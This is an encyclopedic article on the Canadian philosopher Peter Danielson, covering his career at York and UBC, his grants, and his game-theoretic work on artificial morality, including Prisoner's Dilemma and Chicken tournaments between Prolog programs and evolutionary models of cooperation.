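# Peter Danielson: his career and his work in computational ethics

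## Education, university posts and present status

Peter Danielson (born 13 May 1946 in New York) is a Canadian and American philosopher who uses computers to work on questions in ethics. He taught at York University in Toronto until 1990 and then at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, where he became professor emeritus in 2016. He also directed UBC's W. Maurice Young Centre for Applied Ethics for most of the decade from 2002. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), his only book as sole author, he had small programs play games against one another to find out whether moral players could do better than amoral ones. He later let such programs evolve, and in the 2000s he turned to studying people through online surveys about new technologies, including robots.

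Danielson describes two interests in an undated directory entry, Expertise Finder's *Peter Danielson, University of British Columbia*. The older interest is theoretical. He wants to use computer models and evolutionary game theory "better to understand how moral and ethical agents interact with social norms". His applied interest is in better settings for making hard choices about technology and the environment.

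### Education and the York years

The dates of Danielson's career come mostly from his *Curriculum Vitae* (2016), which he last updated that December. He took a BA in philosophy at the University of Michigan in 1967, spent a year at Princeton on a graduate fellowship, and moved to the University of Toronto in 1968. He finished his doctorate in 1975, having taught for most of the intervening years, first as an instructor at Toronto (1969–71) and then as a lecturer at York. He became an assistant professor there in 1974 and an associate professor in 1976, and held that rank until he left in 1990, with visiting years at the University of California, Los Angeles (1977–78) and Toronto (1982–83).

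Danielson came to computers early for a philosopher. In 1979–80, when desktop machines had been on sale for only a few years, he founded the Off-Centre for Micro-Computing at one of York's colleges and led a computing initiative for the whole Faculty of Arts. In 1984–85 he was in Tokyo as a software consultant to Sony's New Media Division and a visiting scholar at International Christian University. His first paper on computer tournaments came out the year after he returned.

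### Can it be rational to be moral?

Danielson took the problem behind that paper, and behind most of his later work, from David Gauthier (1932–2023), who reportedly supervised his dissertation. Gauthier taught at Toronto from 1958 to 1980, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *David Gauthier in memoriam*, so he was there throughout Danielson's doctorate. The University of Toronto's *Celebrating David Gauthier* (2022) summarizes his central claim as the view that moral principles are principles of rational choice. Rational choice theory holds that a rational agent picks the action that best serves its own preferences. The theory doesn't specify what those preferences should be. They may be generous or mean, and duty affects the choice only if the agent cares about it.

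On that theory, can it be rational to be moral? Often the answer is an easy yes. A shopkeeper who gives honest change keeps her customers. The trouble starts where the honest act costs more than it brings in, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest case of that kind. In this game each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the row player's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

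| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 3 and cooperating brings 2. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, so a rational player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. The other player reasons the same way, so they end up with 1 each, although they would have received 2 each if both had cooperated.

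A promise beforehand does not help, because it does not change the payoffs. Appealing to decent people's concern for one another does not help either, because the payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about already. If that concern made cooperation the better choice, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a ruler who punishes defectors. With a fine of 2, the lone defector's payoff drops from 3 to 1 and mutual defection drops to −1 each, so cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. This changes the game but leaves the players as selfish as before, whereas Gauthier wanted to change the players. He argued that a rational agent would do well to become what he called a constrained maximizer, disposed to cooperate with others whom it expects to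 cooperate. Danielson's 1992 book is largely an attempt to build such agents and test whether Gauthier was right about them.

### From property rights to Tit for Tat

Judging by their titles, Danielson's early writings were political philosophy on themes close to those of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends property rights and a minimal state. His first article, in 1973, was about distributive justice on a world scale. The online directory PhilPeople lists his dissertation, *The Justification of Property Rights* (1975). He gave a conference talk called "Natural Rights are Property Rights" in 1977 and published an article called "Taking Anarchy Seriously" in 1978. These subjects can lead to game theory, because anyone who takes anarchy seriously has to ask how people could come to cooperate without a ruler to make them, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard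 way of showing why that is hard.

*The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT* (Danielson, 1986) reflects this step. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had invited experts to submit programs for a tournament of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play each other repeatedly. Tit for Tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won the first and second rounds. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

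With the payoffs above, Tit for Tat scores 4 over five rounds against a program that always defects (0, then four 1s), while the defector scores 7. But two Tit for Tat players get 10 each from five rounds together, and two defectors get only 5 each. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it wins tournaments because it does so well with other cooperators and loses so little to the rest.

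Rapoport had denied that this sort of success had any moral meaning. He thought it might show only simple reinforcement, "devoid of ethical overtones". Danielson disagreed, and based his argument on a distinction between ethical principles and moral rules. An ethical principle, at the upper level, sets a player's ultimate aim. An Egoist wants the highest score for itself, a Universalist wants the greatest gain for everyone, and a third kind of player might want equality. At the lower level is a moral rule, such as Tit for Tat, which the player adopts because it serves the principle. On this view, Tit for Tat's moral standing depends on which principles it serves, and experiments can determine that.

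He took the entries from Axelrod's first tournament and projected them forward for ten generations, with the more successful programs making up a growing share of the population. He defined success by what an Egoist would want in one version and by what a Universalist would want in the other. Tit for Tat came first in both, with about twice the population of the runner-up, which was a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi under Egoism and one by Nydegger under Universalism. An egoist and a universalist could therefore disagree completely about what matters and still settle on the same rule of conduct.

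The evidence for this is thin, as Danielson acknowledged. He could not fit Axelrod's second, larger tournament into what he called "my very small computer", and he set the extinction pressure high for the same reason. He also changed the scoring so that programs no longer earned points from games against copies of themselves. Axelrod had included those games, but Danielson thought that this might beg a question in moral theory. The change made almost no difference; in the first tournament it swapped ninth and tenth place.

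Danielson's answer was less clear for equality. He imagined a game in which one player gains more from cooperation than the other. If the player who gains less wants equal scores, she has to defect occasionally (one time in six, with his numbers), and a partner who follows Tit for Tat will punish her for it. He suggested that a player who cared about equality might do better by defecting only when the other player is five points ahead, but he did not test this rule.

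Two features of the paper carry over into Danielson's later work. The first is his liking for programs as a way to state moral rules. Axelrod's contestants had to submit code, which leaves no room for vagueness, and Danielson saw this as a "welcome standard of clarity" for moral philosophy too. The second is his habit of separating what a player wants from the rule it follows. He credited some pages of Nozick's book with inspiring his account of how these two levels connect, which links the account directly to his work of the 1970s.

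The paper could not resolve Gauthier's question about players who hold back when defecting would benefit them more. Tit for Tat needs a previous move to copy, so it doesn't help two players who meet only once. In a long series, an egoist who plays it gives nothing up, since cooperating today secures cooperation tomorrow. Gauthier's own book, *Morals by Agreement*, came out in the same year as Danielson's paper, and Danielson's talks over the next few years included "Moralities by Disagreement" (1986) and "Closing the Constraint Dilemma" (1987). The phrase "artificial morality" first appears in the title of a talk he gave in Hamilton, Ontario, in October 1989. In 1990 he spoke at a Stanford conference on computers and philosophy about the Prisoner's Dilemma and Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

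### The University of British Columbia

York's Faculty of Arts offered him money in 1990 for "Artificial Morality Software & Book", and a fellowship that would have released him from teaching. He declined both. That was the year he moved to Vancouver, which is presumably why. A date of 1995 for the move is also in circulation, but Danielson puts his arrival in 1990, and 1995 is when he became a full professor. His posts at UBC overlapped:

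| Years | Post at UBC |
|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | Associate professor |
| 1990–2001 | Senior research fellow, Centre for Applied Ethics |
| 1995–2001 | Professor, Department of Philosophy |
| 2001–2016 | Mary and Maurice Young Professor of Applied Ethics |
| 2002–2007 and 2008–2012 | Director, Centre for Applied Ethics |

In 1996 he was also a research associate at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna.

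The Centre does research in applied ethics, which it describes as using both moral theory and social science to address practical questions. Bioethics Today's *W. Maurice Young Centre for Applied Ethics* lists its fields as science and technology, organizations, animal welfare and the environment, and research ethics. The Centre is now part of the School of Population and Public Health in UBC's Faculty of Medicine. Given Danielson's interests, the social science was the important part because it gave him a reason to collect data.

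Much of his early work there was on building up the field. He took part in three projects led by Michael McDonald and funded between 1991 and 1997 by the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the main Canadian funder for philosophy: a workshop, a national network for business and professional ethics, and another for applied ethics in general. He also worked on a climate ethics project under the philosopher Thomas Hurka (1990–93). His own modeling received much less money. SSHRC gave him a little under $20,000 a year for "Evolving Artificial Moral Ecologies" from 1996 to 2000, and about the same for "Modeling Ethical Mechanisms" from 2003 to 2006.

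Danielson's large grants were for work on genomics. Genome Canada, a national funding body, gave $400,000 a year to "Democracy, Ethics, and Genomics", a project led by Michael Burgess with Danielson as one of the co-investigators. From 2006 to 2010 Burgess and Danielson jointly led a $2 million project on how to organize research into the ethical and social side of genomics. They also ran the $345,000 ethics part of a $15 million study of the Atlantic salmon genome.

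Danielson's list of grants seems to include his unsuccessful applications, which is unusual. He marks each entry F or NF, which appears to mean funded or not funded. Eight more genomics bids with Burgess are marked NF, as are all five of his applications to SSHRC for periods starting in 2007 or later. One of those five was "Artificial Morality II" (2011–14), a $178,590 proposal about moral mechanisms for war, traffic and the internet. If NF does mean not funded, the sequel to his book never got its main grant. The surveys of those years seem to have been funded by genomics grants and small sums, such as $5,000 from the Canadian Council on Animal Care in 2010 and $50,000 from a UBC teaching fund in 2011–12.

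He supervised two doctorates in philosophy at UBC: Chris MacDonald's on the moral significance of social conventions (1995–99) and Rana Ahmad's on risk (2003–09). Both became his co-authors. His postdoctoral fellows included William Harms (1998–99), Hendrik Blok (2000–02) and Alex Mesoudi (2006–07), who wrote with him on ethics and cultural evolution.

Late in his career he taught in Cognitive Systems, a UBC program that combines philosophy, linguistics, psychology and computer science. His course, Cognitive Systems 300, was on understanding and designing such systems, and he taught it in both terms of 2014–15. UBC Wiki's undated page *COGS300* lists him and the computer scientist David Poole as instructors, and gives the topics as agents and their controllers, probability and causality, and utilities and decisions. UBC Wiki's *COGS 300* describes a later version of the course, in which students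 use machine learning to design a robot and enter it in a tournament. It is not clear whether that exercise goes back to Danielson.

### Since 2016

Danielson's last post at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ended in 2016, and he called himself professor emeritus in his CV that December. He still has the title. The W. Maurice Young Centre for Applied Ethics' *Peter Danielson* page used it in June 2025, and UBC's *Emeritus Faculty* list included him in August 2026.

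The most recent publications in Danielson's own list and on PhilPeople date from 2015, and he left the headings for submitted work and work in progress blank in his CV. The last talk he records is "Autonomous Vehicles: Two Surprises for Ethics", given at Southeast University in Nanjing on 19 October 2016. As of December 2026, no later publication, talk or course of his has been found.

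## The program tournaments of Artificial Morality

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier assessed the rationality of dispositions, or standing ways of choosing, rather than individual actions. He compared his constrained maximizer with a straightforward maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest payoff for itself. The constrained maximizer cooperates conditionally, defecting against anyone it expects to defect.

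### Why constraint could pay

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because it brings the highest utility one can in practice get from dealing with others who have it. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are the same as before (3, 2, 1 and 0) and all players can see each other's dispositions. Two constrained maximizers then get 2 each when they meet. A straightforward maximizer gets only 1 from anybody and never the 3 for defecting alone, because the constrained players see its disposition and defect too.

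Real people can't see one another's dispositions so clearly. Gauthier called them "translucent", meaning that others can judge them better than by guessing but not with certainty. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one into cooperating. With the payoffs above, Gauthier's formulas for the expected payoff become:

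- constrained maximizer: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2*rq*

Both players start from 1, the payoff of mutual defection. The constrained player gains a point whenever it finds another constrained player and loses a point whenever a straightforward maximizer fools it. The straightforward player gains two points for each player it fools. The constrained player therefore does better when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population is constrained, *p* has to be more than three times *q*. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the constrained player expects 1.3 and the straightforward one 1.2. If only one player in ten is constrained, *p* has to be more than 11 times *q*.

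The argument fails if nobody can tell one disposition from another. A constrained maximizer then has to treat everyone alike, so *p* can never be larger than *q*, but the condition requires *p* to be at least twice as large as *q*.

### Dispositions as programs

Gauthier assumed that agents could often recognize one another. Danielson wanted to see how they could do it. According to Philipps's *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994), he wrote players as Prolog programs that can recognize each other's strategies, and had them meet in single encounters. A Prolog programmer states facts and rules and asks the machine what follows from them, so a reader can run a moral principle as well as read it. Danielson thought that the language "goes a remarkable way towards that philosophical dream, the automatic argument testing machine", a remark that appears in *Rational Choice for Machines*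 (1997), a critical notice of the book in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*.

The single encounter was a change from Danielson's 1986 paper, in which he had defended the moral significance of Tit for Tat. He had also once spent the "better part of a weekend" on a program that he was sure would beat Tit for Tat, but it failed. By 1992, according to Philipps, he classed reciprocity in repeated games as merely a mechanism of selfishness. A test of morality therefore needed a game played only once. Some theorists doubt that real life contains many such games, but Danielson wrote that "if one-shot games did not exist, moral theorists would need to invent them".

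His two main players are the conditional cooperator and the reciprocal cooperator. The conditional cooperator, which is his version of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with any player that will cooperate with it. The reciprocal cooperator cooperates only where its cooperation is needed to get the other's. Philipps's notation makes the difference easy to see. There are four simple rules for responding to another player's move, and the two programs treat them as follows:

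| The other player's rule | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Defects |
| Cooperate with cooperators, defect against defectors | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Defect against cooperators, cooperate with defectors | Defects | Defects |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects |

The programs differ only in the first row, but reciprocal cooperation requires more information. A conditional cooperator needs information about what the other player will do. A reciprocal cooperator also needs information about what the other player would have done if the reciprocal cooperator had defected, which requires access to the other player's rule. Philipps counts 2 possible moves, 4 rules for responding to moves, 16 rules for responding to those rules, and 65,536 at the next level.

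The obvious design for a conditional cooperator, running the other player's program to see whether it cooperates, fails when two such programs meet. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. A simple solution is for each program to compare the other's text with its own before running anything, and to cooperate if they match.

Philipps found the worse deadlock between two reciprocal cooperators. Neither can safely commit itself first, because the other would exploit it. He suggested that, by default, two players who follow the same rule should cooperate when that rule doesn't settle what to do. He noted that Danielson had already proposed a more restricted version. A reciprocal cooperator doesn't deadlock with a conditional cooperator. It can tell from the other's rule that only cooperation will bring cooperation, so it cooperates, and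 the conditional cooperator does the same.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues worked on a similar problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), where programs read each other's source code. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It looks for a proof instead of running its opponent, which avoids the loop of two programs running each other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots will cooperate even if their source code differs. Their PrudentBot defects against a program that cooperates with everybody, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

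### A worked tournament

A small illustrative round-robin, not Danielson's own, shows how much the one different row affects a program's score. Each of four programs plays one Prisoner's Dilemma against every entrant, including a copy of itself. Each row gives the points one program earns.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
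|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both discriminating programs beat the defector, as Gauthier's argument requires. But the reciprocal cooperator also beats the conditional cooperator, and its extra point comes entirely from exploiting the unconditional cooperator. Without that entrant, the two discriminating programs tie at 5 points and the defector scores 3.

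*No Place to Hide* (1996), another article in *Dialogue*, sums up Gauthier and Danielson as both holding that nice guys finish first, with Danielson adding that these are "not necessarily the nicest guys".

### A moral monster?

In *Moral Artifice*, Gauthier (1988) replied to Danielson and two other reviewers of *Morals by Agreement*. Gauthier didn't welcome the reciprocal cooperator and, according to Philipps, called it a "moral monster". Danielson used the phrase as a chapter title, adding a question mark.

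He could answer that the program is at least rational. The unconditional cooperator will cooperate anyway, so cooperating in return gains the program nothing. Philipps gives the example of two merchants. One always sells at a fair price, while the other does so only if the customer bargains for it. On the usual theory of rational choice, the second merchant has simply noticed which customers will pay more.

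Danielson argued that the less generous program is also the better morality. He reasoned that in a society where conditional cooperators are common, they support one another and also the unconditional cooperators, whom defectors exploit. Reciprocal cooperators drive out the unconditional cooperators, and the defectors with them. The worked tournament shows the same pattern. With the unconditional cooperator present, the defector scores 6 to the conditional cooperator's 7, and gets half its points from the unconditional cooperator. Without the unconditional cooperator, the defector trails 3 to 5.

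The reciprocal cooperator is still a moral agent in Danielson's sense, since he took impartial self-constraint to be the mark of morality. When it meets a conditional cooperator, it cooperates for a payoff of 2, although defecting against a cooperating player would bring 3.

Philipps thought that the argument went badly wrong when applied to people. He compared it to a farmer killing the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. As policy, it might mean getting rid of careless people so that profiteers have nobody to cheat or, in his harshest example, asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He also likened it to Jeremy Bentham's defense of usury, which held that moneylenders do society a service by shaking people out of their sluggishness. That sort of reasoning persuaded German liberals to leave usury out of the criminal code of 1871, though the omission didn't last long.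 Philipps concluded that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality had failed, but he still took Danielson's results seriously because people do argue this way about law and politics.

He also doubted that exploiting the generous is always the more rational policy. Bargaining takes time. The sociologist Max Weber had pointed out that American department stores did very well by offering everyone the same low price without haggling, and that the practice had religious and moral origins. Two reciprocal cooperators have good reason to distrust each other, whereas players who pass up some chances to exploit can build trust. This seems to me the stronger of his two objections because it challenges Danielson on his own terms. The worked tournament has no penalty for haggling, and a penalty of little more than a quarter of a point per match would erase the reciprocal cooperator's lead.

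### Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma it costs nothing to answer defection with defection. That isn't true of Chicken, which Danielson thought no less important. Philipps illustrates the game with two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. If both work on the dike before a storm, it holds and neither loses much time. If only one works, it still holds, and the other has a free day. If neither does, the sea comes in. With the same four payoffs, the table becomes:

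| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, a conditional cooperator that meets an unconditional defector gets 0 by defecting too and 1 by giving way, so a player who wants points should give way. But if enough players do so, an unconditional defector does better than an ordinary cooperator, because it gets 3 from each of them instead of 2. Philipps writes that promises help people to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the effective tool in Chicken is a threat.

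In Chicken, a bully does well by giving way to tough players and standing firm against soft ones. Two simple bullies get stuck because each waits to see whether the other is tough or soft. Philipps worked out the rule for a more sophisticated bully that can also handle simple ones. It differs from the reciprocal cooperator's rule only in giving way to a player that always defects. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson's moral robots outdo amoral competitors in games like Chicken as well as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even so, a high score is harder to read as a sign of good character in Chicken. Philipps concluded that legislators may have more reason to step in where a situation resembles Chicken.

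### Testing and copying principles

Danielson also let players communicate, test one another's principles and copy them. Communication gives a player something to inspect, testing lets it find out how a principle behaves before relying on it, and copying lets it replace the principle it started with. In the worked tournament, the unconditional cooperator scores 4 points and the reciprocal cooperator scores 8, so the first has an obvious reason to copy the second. Once it does, the reciprocal cooperator has nobody left to exploit and loses its advantage over the conditional cooperator.

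*Rational Choice for Machines* reports that, toward the end of the book, Danielson held that what best advances a player's interests lies "in the manner in which he chooses these principles", rather than in particular acts or the principles themselves.

Inspecting an opponent may take resources, and Danielson devoted a chapter to information and what it takes to obtain it. If each discriminating program in the worked tournament loses a quarter of a point per match for examining its opponent, the conditional cooperator drops to 6, level with the defector, and the reciprocal cooperator drops to 7. In a population with no defectors, the unconditional cooperator would do better than the conditional one because it avoids this deduction. As unconditional cooperators spread, the population would become easy for a new defector to exploit.

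### Does winning prove anything?

The tournament supports the first of Gauthier's two steps better than the second. A person who has gained others' trust by being a constrained maximizer would still gain more by defecting when the time comes to act. The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated this difficulty with a puzzle, which Orr's review of *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution* (2000) recounts. A rich and very perceptive woman will pay you a million dollars at midnight if she believes that you then intend to drink an unpleasant toxin at eight the next morning. By eight you will already have the money, and drinking will only make you ill. Kavka and the philosopher Michael Bratman thought that you could not form the intention knowing this, but Gauthier thought that you could.

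A Prolog player runs the rule that it has shown to the others and can't reconsider it. The tournament can therefore show that a fixed disposition benefits the player that has it, but not that a person free to reconsider would be rational to stick to it. Danielson objected that the standard theory, by defining rationality as unconstrained choice, "makes morality irrational by definition". This is a fair objection to settling the matter by definition, but it doesn't by itself show that sticking to the disposition would be rational.

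It is debatable whether a winning program deserves to be called moral. Danielson sought what he called a fundamental justification of morality, one that uses no moral concepts. An obvious objection is that showing that constraint is useful does not show that it is right. Points are also a crude measure of benefit, since the pleasure of working with others and the pride of managing alone may have no common scale. The players also have no friends or families, whose claims make up much of ordinary morality.

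Danielson answered part of this criticism by saying that he was not describing human nature. He assumed self-interest because it makes cooperation hardest to justify. He also declined to justify rationality itself, on the ground that every argument has to start somewhere, and *Rational Choice for Machines* agrees that the project needs no ultimate foundation. These replies defend his starting point, but they don't show that the result is morality, and Philipps's examples of the merchants and asylum seekers still count against him on that point.

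The assumption that players can read one another is easier to defend for software than for people. In *Why Cooperate* (2006), the game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the idea that people reliably signal their strategic dispositions, which he attributes to Gauthier among others. Defectors have an incentive to fake, because one who passes for a cooperator gets a payoff of 3. Programs can publish their text, but a player also needs assurance that the published text is the one that will run.

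The result also depends on which programs enter. Philipps pointed out that people who regard the reciprocal cooperator as a monster could adopt a rule of refusing to cooperate with it. If the worked tournament includes a program that follows this rule but otherwise behaves like a conditional cooperator, the conditional and reciprocal cooperators tie at 9. With a second copy of the new program, the conditional cooperator wins by 11 to 10. Orr's review endorses the general point that no strategy is best regardless of the other players' strategies, which Axelrod had proved for repeated games. Danielson's tournament refutes the claim that amoral players must always come out ahead, but it can't establish that reciprocal cooperation is the best morality for every population.

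### The book's place in machine ethics

The book had few readers among people who study simulations, to judge by Orr, who called it "worryingly under-rated and little known". Philipps, at the University of Munich's institute for legal philosophy, was the first to extend it to law, soon after it appeared. He treated the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of contracts that no court will enforce. His example was plea bargaining in Germany, which lawyers and judges practised although the law did not allow it. A judge could ignore the deal after the defendant had confessed. Philipps proposed breeding new rules by splitting and recombining old ones. Crossing the conditional cooperator with the bully, for instance, produces the reciprocal cooperator. He wanted people to select among the new rules by moral standards rather than by success in the game.

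Philipps also thought Danielson's title phrase, "artificial morality", too elegant to confine to single encounters, and later writers have used it far more broadly. Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, cites the 1992 book for the name when describing efforts to build morality into robots. Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, uses the term for the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to give machines moral capacities, and keeps "machine ethics" for the philosophical study of that work. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, treat "artificial morality", "computational ethics" and "machine ethics" as names for the same field.

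Okamoto credits Danielson with the name, which is a weaker claim than calling him a pioneer of the field. Others came to the subject differently. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen (2010) traces his interest to a list of problems on which a leading AI researcher thought philosophers could help, and to an invitation from an AI journal.

In 2009, Danielson reviewed *Moral Machines* by Allen and Wendell Wallach, who doubted that anyone could program ethical theories directly into robots. In response, he cited a system by Pereira and Saptawijaya that applies a principle about when harmful side effects are permissible. It was written with the same kind of logic programming that he had used in 1992. An advantage of such a program, he argued, is that people can understand the reasons for its choices. He also saw no need for machines to copy human morality. He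 suggested that a better guide for the foreseeable future would be our experience with dogs, which can learn to follow some rules under some temptations while their owners remain responsible for them.

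## Evolutionary models of cooperation

Danielson invented the players in his 1992 tournaments himself, which is a weakness because an author who hopes that cooperation will win may choose players that let it win, perhaps without noticing. If a computer generates the players instead, an amoral program that outscores the moral ones can appear and spread. The author can still bias the results through the choice of game and of the parts from which the computer builds the players.

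### Selection

The simplest evolutionary model is the kind Danielson used in 1986, with fixed entrants whose numbers depend on their scores. Its standard form is replicator dynamics, in which a program's share of the population grows or shrinks each generation in proportion to its average score. The following table shows two runs with programs from the worked tournament, both starting from equal shares. The first includes all four programs, and the second leaves out the reciprocal cooperator, which exploits players that cooperate with everybody.

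| Share after ten generations | All four programs | Without the reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | under 1% | 11% |
| **Unconditional defector** | under 1% | 9% |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 42% | 79% |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 58% | – |

The first run supports Danielson's claim that reciprocal cooperators drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the defectors. In the second run, the defectors initially rise from 33% to 37% by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, then decline more slowly than in the first.

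Danielson explained replicator dynamics in a 2004 handbook chapter, "Rationality and Evolution". According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the theory of rational agents and the theory of replicating strategies are, remarkably, "isomorphic", meaning that they have the same structure. The players in an evolving population may be "mindlessly simple", but they can reach the same outcomes as careful reasoners. If that holds generally, an evolutionary simulation can help answer Gauthier's question about what it is rational to be.

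### Genetic programming

Selection alone can only choose among the programs it starts with. Genetic programming also creates new ones, in a repeated cycle:

1. The computer assembles a population of programs at random from a small vocabulary, such as "cooperate", "defect" and "if the other player would cooperate with me, do this; otherwise do that".
2. The programs play one another, and each one's points become its score.
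3. The computer copies high scorers into the next generation more often than low scorers.
4. It varies some of the copies, either by changing a piece at random (mutation) or by swapping pieces between two programs (crossover).
5. The new generation plays, and the cycle starts again.

Philipps's cross between the conditional cooperator and the sophisticated bully shows how crossover works. Each rule is written as four letters, C for cooperate and D for defect, which give its responses, in order, to players that always cooperate, return like for like, return the opposite, and always defect. The conditional cooperator is CCDD and the sophisticated bully is DCDC. If the computer cuts both after the first letter and swaps the ends, one offspring is DCDD, the reciprocal cooperator, which nobody had to design. The other is CCDC, which cooperates even with unconditional defectors. It would do badly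 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nobody has to remove it.

Strictly speaking, a method that swaps letters between strings of fixed length is a genetic algorithm. Genetic programming swaps whole branches of programs, so the offspring can be longer and more complicated than either parent.

Danielson's work on evolving programs dates from the mid-1990s. According to his CV, he organized a cognitive science conference in Vancouver in February 1994 and the next year published "Evolving Artificial Moralities", whose subtitle mentions genetic strategies, spontaneous orders and "moral catastrophe". He described his use of genetic programming in "Evolutionary Models of Cooperative Mechanisms" (1998). Orr explains that this method lets strategies borrow parts of other successful strategies, whereas in an ordinary evolutionary tournament the unsuccessful ones die out. Orr considered this an improvement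 on a 1987 paper by Axelrod, which used a genetic algorithm for a similar purpose.

Borrowing is also a better model of how people change their morals. A person can adopt a neighbor's habit of keeping promises without the rest of the neighbor's character, and the habit can spread without anyone dying. Danielson had already let players copy one another's principles in 1992, but the new method let them copy parts of principles and form combinations he had not written.

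Danielson put simulators on the website of his research group, Evolving Artificial Moral Ecologies, where readers could run them. They included his own from the 1998 chapter and one used by the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

### Modeling Rationality, Morality, and Evolution

Danielson's chapter appeared in *Modeling Rationality, Morality, and Evolution* (1998), a collection he edited for Oxford University Press. It was the seventh volume in a Vancouver series on cognitive science, and probably grew out of the 1994 conference, which was also the seventh. The book is about whether it is rational to be moral, and whether independent agents need coercion to cooperate. Gauthier, Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen wrote about practical reason, and other contributors built models or ran simulations.

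One of the philosophers, Elliott Sober, questioned the parallel between reasoning and evolution, in which fitness plays the part of utility. He argued that the two can favor different choices. Skyrms's chapter, on what happens when players do not meet at random, suggests how. Suppose that cooperators meet other cooperators 80% of the time and defectors meet them only 20% of the time. With the usual payoffs, cooperators average 1.6 and defectors 1.4, so cooperation spreads. But a player who has already met her partner, and whose choice cannot affect the partner's, still gains a point by defecting. Evolution can therefore favor a choice that the standard theory of rational choice calls irrational. So Danielson's simulations support the second step of Gauthier's argument no better than his tournaments did.

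Louis Marinoff's chapter tested twenty strategies against one another in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of 1,000 rounds. One family of strategies made its first 100 moves at random, observed how the other player responded, and then adjusted its play to score as high as it could against that player. According to Orr, these strategies did well against everything except one another. When two of them met, each could observe only random moves, and they tended to get stuck in mutual defection. Danielson's next major paper addressed a similar problem among cooperators.

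### Competition among cooperators

Danielson published two pieces on reciprocity in 2002. The shorter was a commentary on the psychologist Howard Rachlin, who had claimed that there is "no essential difference between self-control and altruism". Danielson used a simple learning program to show that learning self-control resembles learning to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He found the claim too strong, however, because the resemblance holds only when the other player reciprocates, as Tit for Tat does, and a patient player gains nothing against one that always defects.

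The longer paper, *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002), is about what happens when the reciprocators differ from one another. Danielson started from work by the economist David Levine on experiments in which people bargain or contribute to a common fund. In one standard bargaining game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers. Self-interest can't explain this, because a small sum is better than none, and neither can altruism, because rejecting the offer hurts both players. Levine argued that people's preferences depend on how altruistic they think the other person is.

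In Levine's model, a player wants to maximize its own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by a weight:

weight = (*a* + *λb*) / (1 + *λ*)

Here *a* is the player's own altruism, *b* is the other's altruism as the player perceives it, and *λ* (lambda) measures how much the other's altruism matters. If *λ* is 0, the player cares equally about everybody, kind or unkind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises the other's by two, so a player with these preferences cooperates when the weight is above one half.

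Take three players who all have a *λ* of 0.5 and differ only in altruism. This is an illustration of Levine's formula and not one of Danielson's simulations. Each row gives one player's weight and move:

| | Other is generous (0.9) | Other is moderate (0.6) | Other is mean (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generous (0.9)** | 0.90, cooperates | 0.80, cooperates | 0.63, cooperates |
| **Moderate (0.6)** | 0.70, cooperates | 0.60, cooperates | 0.43, defects |
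| **Mean (0.1)** | 0.37, defects | 0.27, defects | 0.10, defects |

All three care about how kind the other player is, yet they behave like an unconditional cooperator, a conditional cooperator and an unconditional defector.

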